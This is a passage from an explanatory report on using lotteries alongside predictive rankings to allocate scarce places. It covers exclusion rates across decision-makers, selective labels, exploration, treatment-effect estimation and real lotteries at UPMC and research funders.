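| Resampling | Decision tree | 74% | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Outliers | Logistic regression | 1.2% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Outliers | Random forest | 1.0% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Outliers | Decision tree | 3.0% | 0.7 | 0.1 |

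Resampling did at least as well as the boundary draw in most of the tests. The main exception was the decision tree when only a tenth of the pool got a place. In that case, resampling allocated 97% of the places by lottery and lost 4.9 points, while the boundary draw lost 1.2.

The outlier method's losses are small only because it fills so few places by lottery. Dividing each loss by the share of places drawn gives a gap between A and G of between 20 and 40 points. So unusual people with top scores had the predicted outcome far more often than unusual people in general. In these records, the scores were still informative about unusual people, contrary to the method's assumption that their scores deserve little trust.

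The US census income records support the same conclusion. With a fifth of the pool flagged as unusual, the outlier method lost 6 to 8 points, and the gap between A and G was just over 40 points for all three types of model.

The census records also show that a draw loses more when the model is more accurate. With a random forest, a boundary draw that filled 49% of the places from 26% of the pool lost 3.6 points, more than four times the loss from a draw of about the same size in the Swiss data. The loss was larger because the share of people with the predicted outcome fell faster with rank. The paper's precision figures imply that this share was 85% in the top quarter of the census pool and 58% in the next quarter. In the Swiss pool, the figures were 64% and 49%.

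In the hospital simulation from *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain and colleagues tried a smaller boundary draw. They gave three quarters of the places by rank and drew the rest among the next people in line, with two people for each remaining place. The loss was between 0 and 2 points, depending on how many patients were qualified and how many places there were. But the draw made little difference to who was refused. When a quarter of the pool gets a place, such a draw includes only one person in eight. A patient got the same result in two separate draws 94% of the time, about as often as under two models trained on different samples of the data.

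### Two draws with similar costs

Two draws can cost about the same and still reduce exclusion by very different amounts. In the running example, a *boundary draw* allocates 125 places among the 250 people ranked 126th to 375th. An *open draw* gives 225 places by rank and allocates the other 25 among the remaining 775 people. Assume all decision-makers share one ranking, each holds its own draw, and a person can get a place from several of them.

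The loss is 3.1 points with the boundary draw and 3.8 with the open draw. The open draw moves fewer places, but the loss per place is larger because each one usually goes to someone with a much lower score.

With m decision-makers or rounds, the boundary draw gives

SER = 0.625 + 0.25 × 0.5ᵐ.

The 625 people ranked below 375th never have a chance, so the SER can't fall below 0.625. Under the open draw, each of the 775 people has a 3.2% chance each time, and

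SER = 0.775 × (1 − 25/775)ᵐ,

which keeps falling towards zero. The table adds a Clipped Linear Lottery with a slope of 2.1, which also costs 3.8 points.

| Decision-makers or rounds | Top-k selection | Boundary draw | Open draw | Clipped Linear Lottery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.656 | 0.702 | 0.631 |
| 7 | 0.750 | 0.627 | 0.616 | 0.571 |
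| 10 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.558 | 0.555 |
| 20 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.402 | 0.535 |

The boundary draw does better than the open draw with up to six decision-makers, but worse with seven or more. A job seeker who applies to three employers gains more, on average, if those employers hold boundary draws. An agency that expects to serve the same pool for ten years should prefer an open draw, which gives even the person ranked last a 28% chance of getting at least one place in that time.

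The Clipped Linear Lottery gives a lower SER than either the boundary draw or the open draw with up to ten decision-makers. With two decision-makers, no scheme of the same cost can give a lower SER. The expected SER is then the average of (1 − p)², where p is a person's chance of a place, and chances that rise in a straight line from 0 to 1 minimize that average for a given cost. But only about 12 people would be sure of a place, compared with 125 under the boundary draw and 225 under the open draw. An employer that can't risk losing its strongest applicants may accept a higher SER to guarantee more of them a place.

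With three decision-makers, the boundary draw lowers the SER by 12.5%. The main result of Jain and colleagues' 2024 simulations was a larger cut, of more than 20% for a 2% loss of utility, when there were more than two decision-makers. The boundary draw cannot lower the SER that much here because it gives a chance to only 125 of the 750 people below the boundary, or 17%.

The 20% comes from the best of many designs. For each level of loss, the researchers tried every combination of k′ and n′, in steps of a tenth, and plotted the lowest SER achieved. With bell-curve scores, for example, allocating 100 places by lottery among the 300 people ranked 151st to 450th gives a loss of 1.8 points. If every decision-maker sees the same scores, this lowers the SER by 15% with three decision-makers and 19% with four. That is close to the published figure, which comes from simulations where each decision-maker's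 scores also had small errors. An organisation that copies the design with half the places should expect a smaller reduction than 20%.

### Tracing the trade-off and choosing a point

An organisation can do the same search with its own data.

1. **Find out how outcomes change with rank.** Take past cases that played no part in training the model, sort them by score and calculate the success rate in each twentieth of the ranking.
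2. **List the candidate schemes.** Include a grid of values for k′ and n′, a few open draws of different sizes and several slopes of the Clipped Linear Lottery.
3. **Calculate the cost of each.** Multiply each person's selection probability by the success rate at her rank, add up the results and divide by k. Subtract this from the precision of top-k selection.
4. **Calculate the SER of each.** Use the number of decisions that people in the pool really face. If the other decision-makers will go on ranking, only the organisation's own draw changes a person's chances.
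5. **Drop the schemes that lose on both counts.** If another scheme costs less and leaves fewer people with nothing, there is no reason to keep the worse one, unless it has some other advantage such as more guaranteed places. The remaining schemes form the trade-off curve.
6. **Repeat the calculation with another year's data.** A curve based on one year may reflect luck, especially if the pool is small.

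The first step is often difficult because most organisations never learn how the people they refused would have done. This was not a problem in the Swiss study, which used only people who had received no help, so every outcome showed what happens without it. An employer has no such records for the applicants it rejected. It can use the model's scores for people below the boundary, but if those scores are too low, the estimate will exaggerate the cost. Drawing lots for some places is one way to collect the missing outcomes.

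Choosing a point on the curve requires a judgement about how much each success is worth. The next table shows the choice for three decision-makers that each hold a draw centred on the boundary, as in the running example. Under top-k selection, they would have 656 successes in total, and 750 people would get nothing.

| Share of places drawn | Fewer people with nothing | Successes lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
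| 10% | 19 | 1 |
| 25% | 47 | 6 |
| 50% | 94 | 23 |
| 100% | 188 | 94 |

The number of people spared total exclusion grows in proportion to the share of places filled by lottery, but the number of successes lost grows with the square of that share, so a small lottery loses fewer successes for each person it spares. Filling the first tenth of the places by lottery spares 19 people and loses about one success, while going from half the places to all of them spares another 94 people but loses another 70 successes.

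In this example, when a share d of the places is already in the draw, enlarging it slightly spares 1/d more people from exclusion for each extra success lost. A decision-maker that would give up a success only if at least four more people got a place should therefore stop at a quarter of the places, and one that would accept two should stop at half. The exact rule depends on the scores and the number of decision-makers, but the number of successes lost per person spared usually rises as the draw grows.

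Some organisations won't want to put a value on reducing exclusion. Owen and Varian face a similar problem, since their draws are meant to produce information and few people can say what information is worth. They suggest choosing the smallest draw that achieves a set proportion of what a full draw would. With three decision-makers, an equal draw across the whole pool would lower the SER from 0.75 to 0.42. An agency could likewise aim for a quarter of that reduction and choose the scheme that achieves it at the lowest cost.

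### Whether the cost is real

Jain and colleagues suggest that the utility a lottery seems to give up "may be illusory", because predictions are uncertain and a different selection may be just as good as far as anyone can tell. The count of equally good selections in *Allocation Multiplicity* seems to support this view.

But an equal draw across the whole pool is unlikely to produce one of those selections. In the Swiss data, it would reach 44% on average, and with 250 places, chance typically moves the result by only about 3 points. The ranking's 19-point lead is about six times that.

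The argument is more convincing for draws near the boundary. The Swiss boundary draw reached two fewer long-term unemployed people per 250 places, while chance alone typically changes that number by about eight from one round to the next. An agency would not notice the difference in a single year. The loss would add up to about 100 people over 50 years, but many agencies could reasonably ignore a loss that small.

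A better reason to doubt that lower precision matters is that precision may be the wrong measure. The Swiss figures count how many of the people selected would have stayed unemployed without help, not how many found work because of it. If the people at greatest risk gain no more from a course than anyone else, a lottery can lower precision without reducing the course's total benefit.

There is some evidence that this happens in unemployment services. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses an earlier US model that predicted how long people would claim unemployment insurance. It was more accurate than the models other states had used, but its predictions were generally unrelated to how much people gained from services.

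*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2025) uses data from five randomised trials to compare choosing the people with the worst predicted outcomes with choosing people at random. The trials tested large one-time capital grants for very poor families in India, a US job-training programme, liquorice for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches and small school classes. Because each trial had assigned its treatment at random, Sharma and Wilder could estimate how much people at each level of risk gained from it.

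Choosing by risk tended to do better than choosing at random, but the confidence intervals overlapped in all five trials. In four of them, people at higher risk seemed to gain more on average. In the job-training trial, which was the most similar to the Swiss case, the estimated gain was about the same at every level of risk.

These results suggest that the loss in benefit from a lottery is often much less certain than the loss in precision. Lotteries may still reduce benefit, since most of the estimates favour ranking and a trial too small to detect an advantage can't rule one out. The results also concern random choice across the whole pool, so a draw only among people near the selection boundary would lose just a fraction of whatever advantage ranking has.

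An agency could instead rank people by how much they are likely to gain. Sharma and Wilder found that this would do much better than ranking by risk if the gains could be predicted well. To test this, they let the model use part of each person's actual result, which no agency could do in practice. With only the information available beforehand, ranking by predicted gain clearly beat ranking by risk in just one trial, on class sizes. A lottery would give up more benefit if it replaced a good ranking by gain than if it replaced a ranking by risk, but few organisations have the data to rank people well by gain.

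Some agencies rank by risk because they think the people in greatest need should come first, whether or not they gain the most. For these agencies, the loss of precision is the right measure of a lottery's downside, and the trial results are no reason to discount that loss.

Newer work on evictions also suggests that ignoring individual scores can mean reaching fewer households at risk. *Who Pays the RENT?* (Mashiat, Fowler and Das, 2025) compared two ways of sending outreach workers to tenants at risk of eviction. The workers could visit every home in the neighbourhoods with the most high-risk properties, or only the high-risk properties. An earlier model by Shirali, Abebe and Hardt had suggested that targeting individuals is worthwhile only when inequality between areas is low and the budget is large. Mashiat, Fowler and Das added travel costs, which were higher between neighbourhoods than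 within them, and fitted their model to court records from St. Louis. Targeting individual properties reached considerably more high-risk households, even though the city is highly segregated.

The study concerns visits to whole neighbourhoods rather than a lottery, and it counts the households reached, not the evictions prevented. Still, it shows that scores can remain useful where risk seems to be concentrated in a few places. It also points to the cost of the selection process itself, which precision does not measure. An equal draw needs no scores, so the money saved on scoring could pay for more places. In the Swiss example, however, an agency would need about 360 places in an equal draw to reach as many long-term unemployed people as the ranking reaches with 250. The 110 extra training places would cost far more than software that scores people from existing records. The saving is more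 likely to matter when experts have to read and score every application.

### Why better models can widen the gap between groups

Even if a lottery has smaller drawbacks when the model is inaccurate, improving the model may not remove the need for one. *The Accuracy Trap* (Moon, Tamura and Guha, 2026) argues that better models can deepen exclusion when places are scarce.

Their model has two groups whose true values, such as need or merit, follow bell curves of the same width. The average of group A is higher than that of group B by Δ. Nobody sees a person's true value Z directly. The decision-maker sees a score

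Y = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) ε,

where ε is random noise and ρ is the model's accuracy, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect score. Everyone whose score is above a cutoff t gets a place, and t rises as places become scarcer. Let D be group A's chance of a place divided by group B's. When places are very scarce, D is roughly proportional to

exp(t × ρ × Δ).

Accuracy and scarcity therefore amplify each other's effect. An inaccurate model mixes the groups, because some people from group B clear the cutoff by luck. A more accurate model reduces the role of luck, so the difference between the groups' averages has more influence on who is selected. The effect is strongest when places are scarce and the cutoff is far out in the tail of the bell curve, where even a small difference in averages leaves one group with many more people than the other.

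The next table applies these equations to two groups of equal size whose averages are half a standard deviation apart, as in the paper's simulation. It shows how many times as likely a member of group A is to get a place as a member of the other group.

| Accuracy (ρ) | A quarter of people selected | One in 20 selected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

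The growth is exponential in the cutoff, as the paper says. But the cutoff moves slowly as places become scarcer, so realistic selection rates produce a ratio of two or three, not near-total exclusion. The difference in percentage points meanwhile shrinks. With perfect accuracy, it falls from 16 points when a quarter of people get a place to 5 when one in 20 does. Moon and colleagues defend the ratio by arguing that everyone's chances are small when places are very scarce, so differences in points will always look small.

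In the model, there are only two groups, individual values vary equally within each, and the scores are equally accurate for both. The gap Δ is a fixed input, whether it reflects a real difference in need, past injustice or both. The researchers expect the disparity to be larger if scores are less accurate for the disadvantaged group, as they often are for people with sparse records.

They tested the prediction on records of US breast cancer patients and on 583 families known to a child welfare agency in Toronto. In both datasets, the ratio between the groups rose as places became scarcer. For the cancer patients, it rose from 1.6 when a quarter were selected to about 2 when one in 20 were. The test of accuracy's effect is weaker. The researchers added random noise to existing scores and found that the groups' chances became more equal, which is bound to happen when noise replaces information.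 They did not observe an agency before and after it adopted a better model.

A higher ratio isn't always unfair either. In the cancer data, black patients had a higher predicted risk of dying within five years, so they were more likely to be selected. If the places were for extra care, a more accurate ranking would give more of that care to the group at greater risk, and a lottery would take some of it away. According to the paper, the model predicts the size of the disparity but not whom it harms.

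Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, reach a related result without using bell curves. They compare serving categories of people in strict order with giving each category a fixed share of the budget. Under strict order, the ratio between two groups' chances can grow without limit as the budget shrinks. With fixed shares, the ratio between two categories' chances stays the same as long as neither category has more places than people. If members of one category have a 40% chance and members of another have a 20% chance, halving the budget reduces those chances to 20% and 10%.

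*The Accuracy Trap* suggests that agencies facing severe scarcity should either add places or deliberately make the ranking less precise, by drawing lots within a broad band or by holding a weighted lottery. The cost formula shows that the second option will often worsen outcomes most where the group disparity is greatest, because a steep fall in outcomes with rank increases both the disparity and the loss from drawing lots.

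Keeping an inaccurate model would be a poor substitute for a lottery. The noise in *The Accuracy Trap* helps group B as a whole, but it helps a particular person over time only if it changes from one decision to the next. When three employers share an inaccurate model, they also share its mistakes, and the SER is 0.75 however inaccurate the model is. Separate draws would reduce that figure with little loss in selection quality, because the model's ranking was already poor. A lottery therefore sacrifices the least selection quality where many decision-makers share a weak model. If they later adopt a more accurate one, they should recalculate the loss and may want to make the draw smaller.

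## Using the draw to find out whether the model was wrong

Most organisations have no records of how people who score below the model's cutoff do when they are selected. A lottery selects some of these people, so it produces those records. The organisation can then use them to check whether the model scores some people too low, and whether the places help people less than it assumes.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

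An employer learns how well someone works only by hiring them, and a bank learns whether someone will repay only by lending to them. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, where a "label" is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* gives the example of bail. If a judge denies it, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial. Medical researchers have studied a similar problem, which they call verification bias, since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). It arises when doctors give the definitive test for a disease to only some patients.

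A model trained on such records estimates a different probability from the one the organisation wants, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) writes both in symbols. The organisation wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that a person with features X succeeds. The model estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance of success among people with those features whom someone chose to select. The two differ if the people who made the selections knew something that X leaves out. If nobody ever selected people with certain features, the records contain no outcomes for them, and the model has to extrapolate from people with other features.

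Retraining on new data doesn't correct a model's mistakes about people it never selects. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated a lender that retrained its model in each of 12 rounds. One group made up 15% of applicants, and the starting data included no one from that group who had repaid. The lender never approved anyone from the group, so it never saw one of them repay.

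In a simulation by Chien and colleagues, a lender's own data made its model look more accurate than it was. The model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random person who repays above a random person who doesn't, was 0.795 on the data the lender had collected but only 0.671 across the whole population. When the lender approved a random 1% of the people it would have refused based on the model, the AUC for the whole population rose to 0.738, and the lender approved 14.6% of the group that otherwise got no approvals. A lender that started with representative data approved 58.6% of that group, so the random approvals had corrected only part of the error by the end of the simulation.

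### Why the draw has to reach everyone

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two conditions to recover the missing information. Everyone's chance of selection must be above some minimum, and among people with the same recorded features, selection must be unrelated to how they would turn out. A lottery that gives everyone a high enough chance meets both conditions, because the organisation sets the odds.

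The organisation can then estimate the success rate of the whole pool by giving more weight to the outcomes of people who were unlikely to be selected. If pᵢ is person i's selection probability and yᵢ is 1 if she succeeds and 0 if she doesn't, the estimate is

(1/n) × the sum of yᵢ/pᵢ over everyone selected.

In the earlier open draw, 225 people had guaranteed places and 775 competed for the other 25. Each person with a guaranteed place counts once, and each person drawn counts 31 times, since 775/25 is 31. If 200 of the first group and 11 of the second succeed, the estimated success rate for the pool is (200 + 11 × 31)/1,000, or 54%.

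A boundary draw can't provide this estimate. In the earlier example, the 625 people ranked too low to enter the draw have no chance of selection, so there are no outcomes for them that could be weighted. The draw can show whether the model ranks people correctly near the boundary, but an organisation worried about people its model never selects also needs outcomes for those ranked lower.

Very small chances of selection are not much better than none for testing the model. In the weighted lottery described earlier, the person ranked last has a 0.03% chance. If she got a place, her outcome would be weighted to represent more than 3,000 people, so one lucky result would dominate the estimate.

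With 25 places a round, the organisation has 100 outcomes after four rounds, about 81 of them from people whom the boundary draw would never reach. Suppose that 44 of the 100 succeed, the same rate as in the whole Swiss unemployment dataset. The standard error is √(0.44 × 0.56/100), or about 5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 39% and 49% and almost certainly between 29% and 59%.

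That is enough to expose a large error in the model but not a small one. In the running example, the model's scores for these 775 people average 0.39. A result of 44% is only one standard error higher, which could easily be luck. The organisation would have a four in five chance of detecting an error only if the true rate differed from that average by about 14 percentage points. Halving the standard error would take 16 rounds instead of four.

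It takes even longer to find out whether the model is wrong about a small group. Chien and colleagues consider a group that makes up 1% of the people refused, with a lender that approves 1% of refusals at random. If the lender refuses 100 people a round, it will wait 100 rounds, on average, for one outcome from that group. An organisation that suspects its model misjudges a group can give that group better odds in the draw, as long as it records the odds and uses them in the weighting.

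According to the scores, about 76 people would have succeeded if the organisation had filled those 100 places by rank, around 32 more than with the draw. The organisation recovers some of this loss if the outcomes improve the next model.

An institution can learn about people it refused without a lottery, but only if somebody else selected them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision-makers. If one loan officer approves applicants whom a stricter colleague would refuse, the first officer's records show whether those applicants repay. When everyone follows the same model, these differences disappear, and nobody has any data on the people who are refused everywhere.

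### Choosing uncertain people on purpose

Hedden and Raghavan think this may be the most compelling of the objections to algorithmic monoculture that they consider. Employers who always choose whoever looks best now are *exploiting* what they know. Trying people whose prospects are uncertain is *exploring*, which gives up something today but may lead to better choices later.

Suppose that 60% of an employer's usual recruits succeed. Graduates of a new college would succeed 70% of the time, but nobody knows that yet. If at most two of the first five graduates succeed, an employer that relies on its records will stop hiring from the college and never discover its mistake. The chance of this is 16%. If every employer used the same shared model, those five results would lead all of them to stop hiring from the college. If three employers kept separate records and each tried five graduates, the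 chance that all three would stop is about 0.4%.

Hedden and Raghavan prove a general result of this kind for a choice between two options. When everyone keeps picking the option with the better record for long enough, people who share one record are more likely to misidentify the better option than people split into separate groups. They also simulated firms hiring from 100 candidates over 200 rounds, with no candidate working for two firms at once. Firms that started with separate information did better than firms that all started with the same limited information. But firms made the best hires when they shared a model that pooled the separate information at the start, so a shortage of information seems to do more harm than sharing does.

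They give three reasons not to worry too much. Large platforms such as Google and LinkedIn already experiment with lower-rated results. A little randomness in people's choices can produce enough exploration "for free". And when each person can hold only one job, employers have to move down the list and try people they would otherwise have passed over.

The second reason actually supports a small lottery, since an employer that strictly follows a ranking has no such randomness unless it adds some. The third reason doesn't help the people at the very bottom. If three employers fill 750 jobs from the same list of 1,000 people, they learn nothing about the last 250.

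An employer can also explore without drawing lots. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this with 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company interviewed about 5% of applicants. Li and colleagues trained a standard model on the 2016 and 2017 interviews to predict who would be hired if interviewed. They then built a second version that added an *exploration bonus*:

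score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty.

The uncertainty term is larger for applicants whose features are rare in the training data, so if two people have the same prediction, the one with rarer features ranks higher. The researchers applied both versions to applications from January 2018 to April 2019, adding new outcomes as they went.

| | Company's recruiters | Standard model | Model with exploration bonus |
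| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black or Hispanic share of those chosen for interview | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Share of those chosen who would be hired | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model, it still chose more of them than the recruiters did (14%), and the hiring rate fell slightly. By contrast, forcing the standard model to match the make-up of the applicant pool cut its estimated hiring rate to about 10%.

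The exploring model did about 5 points worse than the standard one, and the gap had closed by the end of the period, though the estimates over time are noisy. Neither model showed clear signs of learning in the real data. To observe learning, Li and colleagues simulated a steady improvement in the quality of Black applicants. The exploring model detected the improvement much sooner, because the standard model selected hardly any of these applicants for interviews.

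The selective labels problem affects these results too. The company never used either model, so the researchers estimated the hiring rates from similar applicants whom recruiters did interview. Those estimates would be misleading if recruiters had spotted strengths that the data didn't show. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so Li and colleagues could check this by comparing strict recruiters with lenient ones. The applicants whom strict recruiters picked were no more likely to be hired, which suggests that the recruiters had no such insight. Li and colleagues also define "success" as the company's managers making an offer and the applicant accepting it, so any bias in the managers' judgement remains in the results.

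An exploration bonus yields more information per place than a lottery, because an equal draw mostly picks common kinds of people the organisation already knows well. But the bonus is less useful for reducing exclusion. It involves no chance, so employers that share the model and its data would all pick the same people. Li and colleagues warn that the benefits may shrink if every firm adopts the method. The bonus also gives almost nothing to someone with ordinary features whose ability is consistently understated in the data. An organisation can discover errors that the model's uncertainty estimates don't reflect only if the people affected have a real chance of selection. Thompson sampling falls in between, since it favours people whose predictions are uncertain but still leaves the result to chance. An organisation could also use a bonus for most of its exploration and keep a few places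 for an open draw as an independent check.

### Finding out whether the places help

Even when a public agency can predict who will become homeless, it often doesn't know whether its housing programme prevents homelessness. To find out, it has to compare people who got a place with similar people who didn't. Everyone's chance of a place must therefore be below 1 as well as above 0, because if everyone in a group gets a place, there is nobody similar to compare them with.

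A randomised controlled trial that gives everyone the same odds answers the question well, but ignores need. Wilder and Welle (2025), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, look for the best compromise. Let Y(1) be a person's outcome with a place and Y(0) her outcome without one. The effect for people with features X is τ(X), the average effect is τ, and p(X) is their chance of a place. The variance of any good estimate of the average effect, multiplied by the number of people in the study, is at least

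V = E[ Var(Y(1)|X)/p(X) + Var(Y(0)|X)/(1 − p(X)) + (τ(X) − τ)² ],

where E means the average over the pool.

- The first term is how much outcomes vary among similar people who get a place, divided by the chance of getting one. It grows when few of them do.
- The second term is the same for people who go without. It grows when nearly everyone with those features gets a place.
- The third term is how much the effect itself differs from one kind of person to another. The choice of odds can't change it.

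Nobody knows the variances before the programme starts, so Wilder and Welle plan for the worst case, in which they are equally large for everyone. They then choose each person's chance of a place, p(X), to minimise the average of 1/p(X) + 1/(1 − p(X)) under two main limits. The average number of places must stay within the budget, and the average of p(X) × u(X), where u(X) is a person's need, must reach a level that the agency sets.

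The sum 1/p + 1/(1 − p) is 4 when p is 50%, about 11 when it is 90% and 101 when it is 99%. Moving someone from 99% to 90% therefore gains a great deal of information and reduces her chance only slightly. The best odds follow an S-shaped curve, which resembles the Clipped Linear Lottery but has rounded corners and never reaches 0 or 100%.

Wilder and Welle tested the method on two sets of records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. One covered 9,213 people eligible for housing assistance, with need measured as the predicted risk of at least four emergency department visits in a year. The other covered 76,052 people released from jail, with need measured as the risk of returning to jail within a year. In both, they simulated the programme's effect, usually as a 10% cut in each person's risk.

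With this compromise, an agency could often keep 90% of the best possible targeting (the share of people headed for a bad outcome who get a place) and still measure the average effect with less than twice as many people as a trial would need. Across the two datasets and three budgets, the number of people needed ranged from about 1.5 to 3 times that of a trial.

An agency that doesn't hold a draw can compare people just above the cutoff with people just below it. Wilder and Welle calculate that this comparison would need four to ten times as many people as a trial, and it would measure the effect only near the cutoff. Simpler lotteries, including a version of softmax, also usually did worse than the optimised odds.

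The method assumes that an agency can decide on each person separately. Many agencies instead keep waiting lists and serve people in a high-priority queue before those in a lower one. Lee, Sundberg and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization*, propose using a lottery to assign people to queues instead of using it to allocate places directly. People at higher risk have a better chance of joining the high-priority queue. The agency then follows its usual rules and serves each queue in order of arrival.

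Suppose there are two queues of equal size and enough homes for 30% of applicants. All the homes go to the first queue, where people have a 60% chance of getting one on average. Someone with a 70% chance of joining that queue has a 42% chance of a home overall, and someone with a 20% chance of joining it has a 12% chance.

If the timing of applications is unrelated to how applicants with similar records would fare, the agency can estimate the average effect of getting a home by comparing those who got one with those who didn't. But more people may apply during a recession, when homes are harder to get and everyone does worse. The comparison would then make the homes look more effective than they are.

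In that case, the agency should compare people by the queue they drew, which is still random. Suppose that, among similar people, 20% of those in the first queue later become homeless, compared with 29% of those in the second. The first queue raised their chance of getting a home by 60 percentage points and lowered their risk of homelessness by 9 points, so getting a home reduced that risk by 9/0.6, or 15 points. This estimate applies only to people who would get a home from the first queue but not from the second.

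Lee and colleagues tested the design on records of 2,317 people from a county housing programme, again with simulated outcomes. The design kept most of the targeting with a modest loss of precision. Comparing people by queue generally needed more people than comparing them by who got a home, especially when there were many queues. The method also assumes that a long wait does no harm in itself, which is doubtful for people without a home.

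### Experimenting on people in need

One objection is that an agency shouldn't use people in trouble as research subjects. Lee and colleagues say that an ordinary lottery is often ethically or administratively impossible in these programmes, because passing over people in greater need would go against the programme's purpose.

The objection is weaker when an agency already holds a lottery for reasons of fairness, because it can collect the outcomes without refusing anyone else. It is stronger when the agency enlarges the draw, or withdraws guaranteed places from people at high risk, only to learn more. The agency then owes those people a good reason, such as serious doubt about whether the programme works, since an agency that never checks may spend years giving people in need something useless.

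The agency can also guarantee places to people in immediate danger and accept that it won't measure the effect on them. If it only wants to know whether its model underrates people, it doesn't have to put the places of the top-ranked people at risk, because the open draw uses only 25 of the 250 places.

Being selected can do harm too. Chien and colleagues point out that a loan made at random may go to someone who can't repay it, and that the offer itself may persuade her that she can. A default would damage her credit record. An interview carries far less risk, so exploration is easier to justify there. A lender could start with small loans, or agree not to report defaults on loans it made at random.

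Chien and colleagues also study an alternative called *recourse*, in which the lender tells rejected applicants what they would have to change to be approved. In the simulation described earlier, this raised approvals in the excluded group to 41.6%, far more than random approval did. But the simulation assumed everyone followed the advice and the changes made them more likely to repay. When the changes improved only their scores, random approval gave the more accurate model. Recourse also doesn't help people refused because of something they can't change.

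Before the first draw, the agency should write down which results would lead it to retrain the model, change the ranking or close the programme, and how many outcomes it needs to see before deciding. If no result would change what the agency does, the hope of learning something can't justify the draw.

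## Running the draw, and what existing lotteries show

Hospitals, research funders and governments already draw lots among people they have assessed or ranked by priority. The organisers of the programmes described here used diagnoses, reviewers' marks, school grades or pay levels, rather than scores from a predictive model, to decide who entered the draw and with what odds. None of them measured the SER, so nobody knows how many of the losers were also refused everywhere else. The programmes do show how to run a draw, who wins and how people react.

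### A hospital lottery with double entries

In December 2021 UPMC, a health system with 35 hospitals, was about to receive 450 courses of an antibody drug that could protect people with weak immune systems from COVID-19. More than 200,000 of its patients might have qualified. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes how a committee of clinicians and community representatives designed a weighted lottery in two weeks. The committee rejected both first-come, first-served allocation and referral by doctors because it expected them to widen existing gaps in access to care.

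The committee limited the first draw to the 10,834 patients with the most severe immune problems, whom staff found by searching medical records. The 1,800 patients in the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods got two entries, partly because they were more likely to catch the virus, and everyone else got one. The chance of being selected was about 3.6% with one entry and 7.0% with two.

The table compares the results with what those odds imply. The third column is a calculation from the paper's figures.

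| | Expected winners with equal odds | Expected winners with double entries | Actual winners | Received the drug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disadvantaged neighbourhoods | 75 | 127 | 131 | 36 |
| Black patients | 32 | 39 | 41 | 3 |
| Everyone | 450 | 450 | 450 | 125 |

The draw worked as designed, but most of the 450 winners never got the drug. Of the winners, 181 declined it, 86 could not be reached by phone, 46 turned out to be ineligible when staff contacted them, and 12 dropped out later. Black patients made up 7.1% of the pool and, because of the extra entries, 9.1% of the winners, but only 2.4% of those treated. Staff reached a smaller share of Black winners than of other winners, a smaller share of those reached agreed, and a larger share had become ineligible, for instance by catching COVID-19.

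UPMC repeated the draw about every two weeks, removing people who had received the drug or died and adding newly eligible patients. By late February 2022 it had offered the drug to everyone in the most severe group, so the lottery affected only how long these patients waited.

Lotteries like this are rare in medicine. *Lottery or Triage?* gives one other example, from Oregon, which used a draw to allocate access to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

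### What research funders have found

Research funders have run more of these lotteries than anyone else. They leave very different amounts to chance:

| Funder | What reviewers decide | What the draw decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British Academy (UK), small grants | Which proposals pass a quality threshold | Which of those get a grant |
| Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) | The ranking of all proposals | Cases at the funding line |
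| Natural Environment Research Council, or NERC (UK) | Which proposals are in the top band, the second band or below | Which proposals in the second band get a grant |
| Volkswagen Foundation (Germany), "Experiment!" | The best 15 to 20 proposals | An equal number of further winners |
| Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education (Germany), "Freiraum" | Which full proposals get a grant | Who may submit a full proposal |

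The British Academy's lottery seems to have changed who applies more than it changed applicants' chances of winning. According to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), researchers of Asian heritage held 11% of awards before the lottery began in 2022 and 17% afterwards. Their share of applications rose from 13% to 19%. If their share of awards had simply grown in proportion to their share of applications, it would have reached about 16%.

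*Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) compares the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowship programmes over the same period. It attributes about 500 extra applicants a year to the lottery, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. This suggests some people had not applied before because they expected reviewers to reject them.

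More applicants also means more rejections. The Academy received about 600 applications a round before the change and over 1,100 in the latest one, which would cut the average applicant's chance by about 45% if the number of grants stayed the same. An employer that announces a lottery could see a similar rise, so its estimate of the effect on exclusion should allow for a larger pool.

The Swiss lottery is much narrower. Panel members score each proposal from 1 to 9, and a statistical model turns the scores into a ranking, adjusting for harsh and generous markers. None of the other programmes comes closer to using a predictive model, but this one combines human judgements and does not predict how a project will turn out. If the funding line falls within a group of equally good proposals, SNSF's *Evaluation procedure* lets the responsible committee draw lots among them or fund none.

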